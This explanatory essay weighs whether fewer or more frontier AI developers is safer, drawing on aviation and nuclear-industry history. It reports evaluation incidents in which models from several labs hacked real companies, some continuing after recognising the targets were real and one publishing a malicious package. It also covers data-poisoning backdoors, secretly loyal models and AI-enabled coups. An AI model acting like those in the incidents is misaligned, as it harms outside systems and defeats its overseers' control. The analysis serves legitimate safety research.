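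But the reason for a shared error doesn't matter to someone who relies on one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. A developer that had a rival's model check its own would face the same problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that counting providers may overstate how varied a group of models is.

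These studies cover exam questions, programs and forecasts. They don't show that models from different developers would turn against people in the same way. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 tests of each other's models found some faults that differed between the two companies' models. The value of β for catastrophic failures is unknown.

### Four developers and one evaluator

Developers can also share a failure because they use the same supplier. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests run by Irregular, a security start-up that evaluates models for all four.

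Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that some of its test environments had internet access by mistake. In one test, the model had to help a malicious employee reach a database at an invented company. The company's name matched a real web domain that Irregular had overlooked, and in a few runs models attacked the real site. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

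Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Meta followed in early August and, CTV News reported, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google confirmed only in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that the model guessed one password and found other companies' credentials in public online repositories. Google had thought the cases didn't need public disclosure because they caused no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

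Irregular calls all of this one underlying issue that began with a single test scenario. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, largely accepts that account and sees the affair more as a supplier management problem than as four companies losing control of their models. But Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, so the mistaken internet connection is more likely to be the common cause than the duplicated name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular hasn't said how many incidents there were.

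The models also behaved differently once they were online. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation from earlier points.

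In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes. After a closer study, it also attributed them to its models' reckless behaviour and to reasoning that was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search. It signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four independently.

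Irregular's error removed one safeguard, isolation from the internet, at four developers at once. The other safeguard was each model's own restraint, which varied. If six more developers had hired Irregular, they would have been exposed to the same error.

Having several developers did help in one respect. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic found a fault that affected four companies. The Record distinguishes the Hugging Face attack from the Irregular cases because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment. However, the industry may be developing a new shared dependence on METR, which Tom's Guide notes has examined incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A danger that METR's methods miss could go unnoticed at both companies.

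### Shared chips, clouds and training data

Evaluators are easier to replace than some other suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan would disrupt every leading American developer, but it might also reduce some of the risks from AI by slowing the race.

Internet services can fail together too. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which routes and protects traffic for many websites, cut people off from both ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

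Developers also train on much of the same text from the public internet. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model. But if the method works on frontier models, someone who put such documents online could affect several developers.

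Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, fears that American AI could become a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with similar weaknesses. He wants to make it easier for smaller firms to enter the market, since they are more likely to try something different. That would reduce the danger only if the new firms worked differently from existing ones. A start-up that refines an existing model on a rented cloud increases the number of developers but adds very little variety.

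### When many users depend on one model

A developer can withdraw a model, or a government can force it to, as happened with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. A model can also start behaving badly while it remains available. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and began to reverse it three days later. One company's mistake reached ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users within days.

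Suppose every hospital in a country uses the same model, which fails on 1 percent of days. They all lose it together three or four days a year. If the hospitals split equally among three independent models, each hospital still loses service on 1 percent of days, but all three models fail together only about once in a million days. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, all three fail together about once every 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

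Spreading users across providers doesn't reduce the average number of failures, but it helps when simultaneous failures are worse than scattered ones. For instance, if only one hospital's system fails, its patients can go to another hospital. Switching models requires spare capacity. If one of three equal providers fails, the other two must each handle 50 percent more work.

Similar models can cause simultaneous harm even when all of them are running normally. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to choose the top quarter of applicants for interviews. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly selected language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, but if any were rejected by mistake, no other employer interviewed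 them.

### Who can overrule a safety decision

A company's safety rules protect the public only if the people in charge follow them. Key-person risk is the danger that an outcome depends on one person's judgement, health or continued presence. This risk depends partly on who can replace a company's directors, because directors appoint and can usually overrule the chief executive.

| Developer | Who controls the board | Main check on that control |
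|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the company's directors | A foundation committee can halt a model's release |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose a majority | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at its parent, Alphabet | Company law and Alphabet's other directors |
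| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of the votes | Company law and Meta's other directors |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk controls its parent, SpaceX | Company law and SpaceX's other directors |

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders can replace directors who defend an unwelcome safety decision. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but doesn't control it, so Alphabet could refuse if he wanted a long pause. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

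OpenAI and Anthropic have given more formal power to people without a financial interest in a release. But nobody has yet seen Anthropic's trust use its power to block something the company's executives and investors wanted.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to remove him, and no investor could outvote them. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

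A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how a dispute over a dangerous model would end, but it does show that legal control can fail if employees can take their skills elsewhere.

OpenAI strengthened some formal checks when it restructured in October 2025, under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. But nearly all the foundation's other directors, including Altman, sat on it when OpenAI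 restructured, so the two boards were hardly independent. Employees could still threaten to leave together.

That threat works because rivals exist. A lone developer's board could more easily dismiss its chief executive, and a founder with most of the votes could more easily overrule the staff.

### Whether more firms spread this risk

Having more frontier developers limits the harm from losing one good leader. If there is only one developer and its cautious chief executive dies or leaves, all frontier development comes under a successor who may be less careful. If there are three developers and one loses its chief executive, the other two still have their original leaders.

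But having more firms also means more people can make a reckless decision. If each person in control has a 10 percent chance of wrongly overruling a safety decision in a given year, the chance that at least one of three does so is again 27 percent.

If a board also has to approve, and it independently makes the same mistake 10 percent of the time, each developer's risk falls to 1 percent and the total for three developers is about 3 percent. Three companies with independent boards are then safer than one company run by one person, where the risk is 10 percent. But if each chief executive picked the directors, so that half of their mistakes share a cause with his, the risk is about 5 percent at each company and 15 percent for the three together, which is higher than for a single company with nobody to check its chief executive.

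## Concentrated control as a catastrophic risk

If frontier AI becomes powerful enough, the people who control it, such as a chief executive whom nobody can overrule, could use it to take over a country. That might be worse than releasing a dangerous model. Having fewer developers may make such a takeover more likely, even if it makes AI less likely to escape human control.

Safety researchers try to make AI do what the people in charge want. A perfectly obedient system wouldn't take power for itself, but it might help its owner take power. If the researchers succeed, a larger share of the remaining danger will come from owners.

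The risk of people using AI to seize power and the risk of AI taking power itself can also rise together. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons, communications and policing, and would have few people left to monitor it. If the AI had its own goals, it could end up in charge instead.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three routes to an AI-enabled coup. The first is to replace the people whose cooperation rulers now need with AI systems. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or stop working. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed only the head of state, nobody could refuse.

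The number of developers makes little difference to this route to concentrated control. A president who wants obedient military systems needs only one company willing to build them, and is more likely to find one among many. Rules about whose orders military AI must follow would probably help more.

The second route is for someone inside a developer to train a model to be secretly loyal to one person or faction. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to systems that the army and police later bought. The loyalty might not have to reach all of those systems, since small forces have carried out coups while the rest of the army stood aside.

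Having several developers helps guard against a hidden loyalty in an AI system because more outside experts could find it, and because the army and police could buy from different companies. But each developer is also another place where someone could plant one.

The third route, exclusive access, depends most on concentration. A group with sole access to the strongest models could use them to plan, hack and design weapons, and nobody else could match it. A long lead has the same effect as a monopoly while it lasts. In the imagined world of one leader and ten followers, the leader would have exclusive access for a year. Leading models have typically kept first place for only about seven weeks, but if AI made research ten times faster, seven weeks would bring as much progress as 70 weeks do now.

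Davidson and colleagues recommend against merging developers unless other risks require it. They want any merged project to have strong protections against coups.

### The case for a single project

Some advocates of a single project also fear a seizure of power, but by a company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have to take charge of AI development before AI far surpassed people. He thought a start-up could neither keep its secrets from foreign spies nor be trusted with so much military power, whereas a government has courts, elections, a chain of command and long experience of keeping generals under civilian control. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

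Ackerman (2026) makes a similar argument from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says oligarchs can't be left in charge of it. But his argument is about who owns the developers rather than how many there are, since a state could own three without merging them.

The strongest argument for an international project dates from 1946, when American officials proposed an authority that would own the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous nuclear plants. They doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes, because the same materials and much of the same equipment serve both power stations and bombs. If the authority alone could lawfully do the dangerous work, anyone else doing it would be breaking the rules, and inspectors wouldn't have to judge intentions. The United States then took a plan to the United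 Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed something similar for AI in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would do all of the most advanced development, with a ban on such work everywhere else. An inspector who found a huge training run outside the consortium could report it without working out whether the model was safe. The plan would also end racing between countries, which a purely Western project can't do. A single leader would find it harder to capture a project run by several governments, unless the country hosting its computers seized them.

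Other advocates say a single project is coming anyway, so people should start designing a good one now. Forethought agrees that early design would be better if a merger were inevitable, but doubts that it is. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. For example, if AI brought in $250 billion a year and a project cost $100 billion, two projects could split the revenue and still make $25 billion each. A government can also protect its interests through contracts and partnerships, without merging developers.

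One developer might still pull far ahead once AI can do AI research. Forethought suggests requiring that developer to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. The developer might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. This would limit its lead, but more copies of the weights would need guarding.

### Why Forethought leans against it

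In Forethought's analysis, Hadshar and Davidson worried most about concentration of power. They found a merger's effects on security and on the race with China too uncertain to settle the question. They expected a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but thought regulation could achieve much of the same reduction.

A single project would have no rivals pushing it to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker tools for opposing it. It would also be closer to the government, because the president has limited time and can give each project more of it when there are fewer. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the state would become less able to judge it from outside.

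Careful design of the project could reduce these dangers. It could be limited to training base models and testing their safety, while many companies adapted the models and competed to sell them. The law could stop it from lobbying, investing in the media or earning its own money. But the project's leaders or the government could later drop these rules, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, whatever its leaders prefer.

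These dangers are the main reason they tentatively opposed a single Western project. But they thought that setting up either arrangement well mattered more than which one was chosen. One arrangement they liked would keep several projects but require a central body's approval before any of them trained a much more capable model.

Hadshar and Davidson listed several ways they could be wrong. It might be impossible to secure several projects well enough, or to regulate the race between them. Someone might design a project that resists coups, or loss of control might be likely enough to outweigh everything else. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) is more hopeful about securing several projects, since it calls for the U.S. government to take responsibility for the companies' security while the companies remain separate.

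### How likely each catastrophe is

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that last point. Let *L* be the chance of losing control of AI with several developers, and let *f* be the fraction of that chance that a single project would remove. Let *g* be the project's addition to the chance of a seizure of power, and *w* how bad a seizure would be compared with losing control. The project is worth having if

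*fL* > *wg*

Suppose the project would cut the chance of losing control, *L*, by a fifth and add 3 percentage points to the chance of a seizure of power. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the project is worthwhile only if *L* is above 15 percent without it. If a seizure of power is half as bad as losing control, the threshold falls to 7.5 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they help explain the disagreement. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts that chance at 50 percent would expect the same project to remove 10 percentage points of risk and add only 3.

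But even if *L* were 50 percent, the project would remove only 1 percentage point of risk if China sped up in response and the project cut the risk by just a fiftieth. Hadshar and Davidson expect *f* to be small for roughly this reason. *f* could be much larger for an international project that China joined, so a person could consistently oppose a Western project and support a global one.

People also disagree about *w*. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or the public rebelled. A country might recover from an AI-enabled dictatorship too, whereas it couldn't recover from human extinction. But if AI systems ran the army and the police, there would be no soldiers to change sides. Forethought fears that such a dictatorship could be permanent.

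### Whether internal checks would hold

The size of *g* depends largely on whether a project would keep obeying its own rules once it became powerful. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent, though a limited one. The United States moved its bomb programme from the army to a civilian commission in 1947, with a special committee of Congress to oversee it, and no president has used the arsenal to take power at home. But a ruler with nuclear weapons still needs soldiers to arrest opponents and officials to run ministries, whereas AI might replace both.

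Congress could also control a project by threatening to cut its funding. That would work only while the project needed the funding, so Forethought's idea of barring the project from earning its own money could be one of the more important safeguards. Courts have a similar weakness because they depend on other people to carry out their orders.

At a meeting on 3 December, the American companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes controls meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Such controls might do little against an owner who deliberately told a model to break the law.

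### What a second developer could detect or refuse

Rivals might find a hidden loyalty that a project's own staff had missed or concealed. In an experiment Anthropic reported in March 2025, its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed.

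A rival company would be in the fourth team's position at best, and its main contribution may be its staff. A court or congressional committee that obtained the weights would need independent experts to examine them, and if there were only one developer, most of the best experts would work for it.

A second developer could also refuse an unlawful order, but refusal stops a government only if every capable developer refuses, whereas any one of them can make the order public. Suppose the government gives the same order to three developers, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of refusing and a 60 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that all three refuse is 22 percent, and the chance that at least one exposes the order is 94 percent. With a single developer, each chance would be 60 percent, so having more developers makes exposure more likely and a complete refusal less likely.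 If the single developer were a state project, both chances would probably be much lower, because its staff would work for the government that gave the order.

In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by putting the company on a supply chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The listing bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic's lawsuit challenging it was still unresolved in June. Around the same time, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. Because other suppliers existed, the public learned of the dispute and Anthropic survived it, but the government could also do without Anthropic, which made the company easier to punish.

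Rivals can also help after a coup has begun. A developer with equally good AI could help a legislature defend its networks or trace an attack. Its AI would have to be nearly as good as the leader's to be much use, so one close rival might provide more protection than ten developers who are a year behind.

### Several companies under one government

Rival developers that answer to the same government may not be independent enough to check it. In 2026 the US government gained more influence over all the leading American developers without merging them.

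On 2 June President Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. The order relies on voluntary cooperation and rules out compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that important developers might decline to take part, and that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers.

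The order also lets the government help choose the trusted partners but gives no criteria for choosing them, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this power against companies in conflict with the administration. Even with several developers, a head of state who could decide which institutions got the best models, and when, would have some of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. By October the government still hadn't published the resulting framework, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system.

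Ten days after signing the order, the administration turned to compulsion, issuing an export control order that briefly suspended Anthropic's newest models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the order covered only foreign nationals, but the company disabled the models for every customer. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around one safeguard. Officials may have had good security reasons, but outsiders couldn't check them.

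In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to review AI's risks and the laws that apply. One of its members, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, has since threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

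Some politicians have also raised public ownership of AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump spoke in June of making Americans partners in these companies, an idea that also appeals to Senator Bernie Sanders. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when a later interviewer asked him about buying stakes, he said "I might." OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, while Anthropic had held no such talks. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government ownership and central management. A 5 percent stake wouldn't give the government control, but it would give officials a financial interest in companies they are supposed to oversee.

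The government also has influence over the companies' suppliers. Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November after a scandal, and the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him within two weeks, after Trump lobbied the directors. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders had discussed using that 1950 emergency law as leverage. A Pentagon official denied this, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors hadn't felt threatened.

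Three American developers are therefore a weaker check on an American president than on one another, though none of this is evidence that anyone was planning a coup. If the danger came from a developer's chief executive instead, the government would be one of the main checks, but a weaker one if it depended on that company. A developer in another country would be more independent of Washington, but it would be subject to its own government.

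### When many people hold powerful AI

Spreading powerful AI widely makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives more people the ability to cause mass deaths. If each of 100 holders had a 0.1 percent chance a year of using AI for a mass-casualty attack, the chance of at least one attack would be about 10 percent a year. Other holders could help with defence, but if AI made an engineered disease much easier to create than to stop, even ten well-intentioned developers couldn't prevent the harm from one malicious user.

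Having several holders of powerful AI could also lead to war. Countries with equally strong AI may deter one another, as nuclear powers have, but only if each could still retaliate after an attack. If AI gave a large advantage to whoever struck first, a balance between them would be dangerous. Very effective policing and global government are powers that a dictator would want, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that civilisation could probably survive only with both if some technology made mass destruction easy enough.

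However, the number of holders can differ from the number of developers. One developer could publish its weights for everyone, while three could each limit their most dangerous models to vetted users. In June Anthropic expanded access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from about 50 organisations to about 200. Davidson and colleagues favour sharing powerful capabilities among several independent institutions, which could include legislatures and courts as well as companies. This would make exclusive control harder without giving everyone the same tools, though each institution would still have to prevent theft or misuse of its access.

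## The safety records of aircraft makers and nuclear reactor vendors

Nobody has yet seen what happens to AI safety when a frontier developer disappears, but the airliner and nuclear reactor industries offer some indirect evidence. In both, a single mistake can be disastrous, few companies supply the market, and accident records go back more than half a century.

Analysts compare periods by accident rate, such as accidents per flight or per year of reactor operation. If having fewer aircraft makers made flying safer, the accident rate should fall faster after a merger than it did before. But technology, training and regulation change over the same years, so a faster fall wouldn't prove that the merger caused it.

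Serious accidents are also so rare that chance can hide a real change. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts three fatal accidents in 35.2 million jet flights in 2025. If the true average were three a year, chance alone would produce six or more in about one year out of 12. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts eight fatal accidents for 2025, partly because it includes turboprops. Airbus and Boeing both leave out the June 2025 Air India crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not settled its cause.

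### From many airliner makers to two

Companies such as Convair, Vickers and Hawker Siddeley once made jet airliners. Lockheed left the business in 1984, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997*, and by the 1990s only Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Airbus sold large jets. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. China's Comac has since entered the market, but Boeing and Airbus still build nearly all large airliners.

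At the end of 1996, Boeing had 64 percent of outstanding orders by value, McDonnell Douglas had 6 percent and Airbus had the rest. The effective number of firms was about 2.0 before Boeing and McDonnell Douglas merged and 1.7 afterward. The merger reduced the number of makers from three to two, but the market was already close to a duopoly.

The FTC, an American competition regulator, allowed the merger because it found that McDonnell Douglas had invested too little in new aircraft and that most airlines would no longer consider buying from it. The European Commission agreed, but also found that the company had affected competition until recently. Twenty airlines said McDonnell Douglas had competed for orders they gave to Boeing or Airbus, and 13 of them said this had influenced the price or terms they got. Since the third maker declined over several years, 1997 is only a rough dividing line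 for a before-and-after comparison.

MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports estimates by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of how many passengers board a commercial flight for each one killed in an accident or deliberate attack.

| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
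| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times, in a shorter period |

Flying became roughly twice as safe each decade both before and after the merger. The biggest improvement came when there were two makers, but it began a decade after the merger. The fatal accident rate had also fallen very quickly when there were many makers. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* cites Boeing data showing a drop from more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969.

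### What made flying safer

Barnett attributes safer air travel to collision avoidance systems, training and the work of regulators and accident investigators. Jet engines, made by separate companies such as General Electric and Rolls-Royce, also became much more reliable. None of these improvements required airliner makers to merge.

Airbus emphasises the role of technology, dividing jets into four generations and calculating that over the past ten years the third had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and the fourth 0.04. Fourth-generation aircraft have electronic controls that stop pilots from making some dangerous manoeuvres. Airbus introduced an airliner with these controls in 1988, when it was still trying to win customers from bigger rivals, so competition may have helped to spread them. But Airbus has an interest in comparing generations this way, since its aircraft make 79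 percent of fourth-generation flights and it puts every version of Boeing's 737 in an older generation. Some of the difference in accident rates may also come from training and maintenance at the airlines that fly older aircraft.

Differences between countries are better evidence that the number of makers doesn't determine safety on its own. MIT News reports that from 2018 to 2022, passengers in the countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the countries with the best. Airlines in both groups buy many of their aircraft from the same two companies, so how airlines and governments run air travel seems to matter a great deal.

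Airlines also learned to share warnings. In 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly escaped, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 NASA, the US space agency, began running a confidential system that lets any pilot report a mistake or danger, and it passes the lessons to the whole industry. A merger between TWA and United might have spread the warning too, but the reporting system lets airlines learn from each other while remaining rivals.

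### How two makers raced to sell a new airliner

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been leaning towards designing an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken longer. In July 2011 American Airlines ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing aircraft were to be 737s with new engines, a version Boeing had not yet decided to build. Boeing approved that version, the 737 MAX, the following month.

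In 1996, American Airlines agreed to buy only from Boeing until 2018. Boeing later promised not to enforce that agreement and two similar ones in order to get its merger approved in Europe. The European Commission therefore helped preserve the competition between the two makers that pushed Boeing to act quickly in 2011.

The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

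The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that a Boeing engineer had questioned this reliance on one sensor during development. In Boeing's simulator tests, one of its pilots took 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay the pilot called "catastrophic".

Boeing also wanted to let airlines move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, which would make the aircraft cheaper to adopt. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so crews had to deal with a system they had never heard of.

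On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off. The aircraft had the same problem the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the system. The crew's notes for maintenance staff didn't mention this. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

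### What the regulator left to Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checking. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees with this authority. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. In an internal Boeing survey that month, 39 percent of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

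The FAA first analysed MCAS in detail after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A draft FAA review completed in February 2019 found that Boeing had broken no rules, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

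The committee blamed regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote its report, and delegating work doesn't by itself prove capture, since the FAA also had too few engineers to do all the work itself. But the case is evidence against the idea that a regulator will oversee companies well if there are only a few of them. The FAA had only one American maker of large airliners to oversee, and it still knew too little about a system that could crash that company's new aircraft.

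Having several regulators helped more. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The United States grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world had. A government that depends on a national champion may be slower to act against it, but other governments' decisions can put pressure on that government.

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. Congress tightened the rules on delegation the next month. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. American accident investigators concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA's enforcement had been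 ineffective.

The FAA took over the final approval of each new MAX in 2019 and let Boeing resume some of that work in September 2025. Two months later a judge dismissed a criminal fraud case against the company at the Justice Department's request, under an agreement in which Boeing committed $1.1 billion to fines, compensation and improvements. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists no MAX destroyed in an accident between the second crash and the end of 2025.

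### Why airlines could not easily leave

An airline that lost trust in Boeing could buy a similar aircraft only from Airbus. At the end of 2019, Airbus had about 6,000 unfilled orders for the A320 family, and it had delivered about 640 that year. At that rate, a new customer would have waited more than nine years. Some customers cancelled, but Boeing kept thousands of MAX orders.

Switching makers is also expensive. The European Commission found in 1997 that airlines save so much by sharing spare parts and pilots across one family of aircraft that they may refuse a cheaper plane from another maker. These savings gave Boeing a reason to keep the MAX similar to older 737s and made it harder for airlines to punish Boeing after the MAX crashes.

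Customers can usually change AI models much faster than airlines can change aircraft. A business can send its requests to another developer within days if its software allows it. So a frontier developer probably has more reason to fear losing customers than Boeing did, at least over faults customers can see.

The 737 MAX is a clear example of two firms racing, but it doesn't show whether five firms would have cut more corners. A monopolist wouldn't have feared losing American Airlines' order and could have taken longer over the design. It might also have kept selling the old 737 and never paid for a replacement. The danger came from a close rival and a large order that Boeing could lose, and a market with only two firms can have both.

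### One reactor design or many

France built its nuclear fleet in a few standard series, and one company, EDF, runs all of it. In late 2021 it had 56 reactors, all of the same basic type and built by the company now called Framatome. American utilities bought from four main vendors, hired different engineering firms and often ordered custom designs.

Richard Lester and Mark McCabe compared French and American reactors in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (1993). They found that operators learned especially well from other reactors at the same site, and attributed much of France's better performance to how its industry was organised. Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel (2015) studied construction costs in both countries and found that experience cut costs mainly when the same firm built the same model again. Both studies suggest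 that standardisation speeds up learning, but neither measured the chance of a major accident.

Records of major accidents can't settle which approach is safer. The United States has had one meltdown at a large commercial reactor, while France's standardised reactors have had none in roughly half as many years of operation. Even if French reactors melted down at the American rate, there would be about a 60 percent chance of no meltdown in that time.

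Standardisation also lets one flaw affect many reactors, as the formula for common-cause failure implies. In October 2021, during a routine inspection of its Civaux plant, EDF found cracks in the pipes of a system that injects water into the reactor in an emergency. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under strain cracks in a corrosive environment. The layout of the pipes contributed to it.

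EDF shut all four reactors of its newest series, then found similar cracks in some reactors of the previous series. By spring 2022, 12 reactors, about a fifth of the fleet, were out of service for checks or repairs related to the cracking. Others were closed for ordinary maintenance, and at one point that summer more than half the fleet was offline. French nuclear output fell by about 23 percent that year.

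But standardisation also helped EDF target its inspections. After finding the first cracks, it could rank the other reactors by design and inspect those most at risk. The older 900-megawatt reactors had a different pipe layout and were much less affected, so even a few variations within the fleet limited the damage. A country with several unrelated designs would probably have had fewer reactors shut down at once, but it would have had to investigate each design separately.

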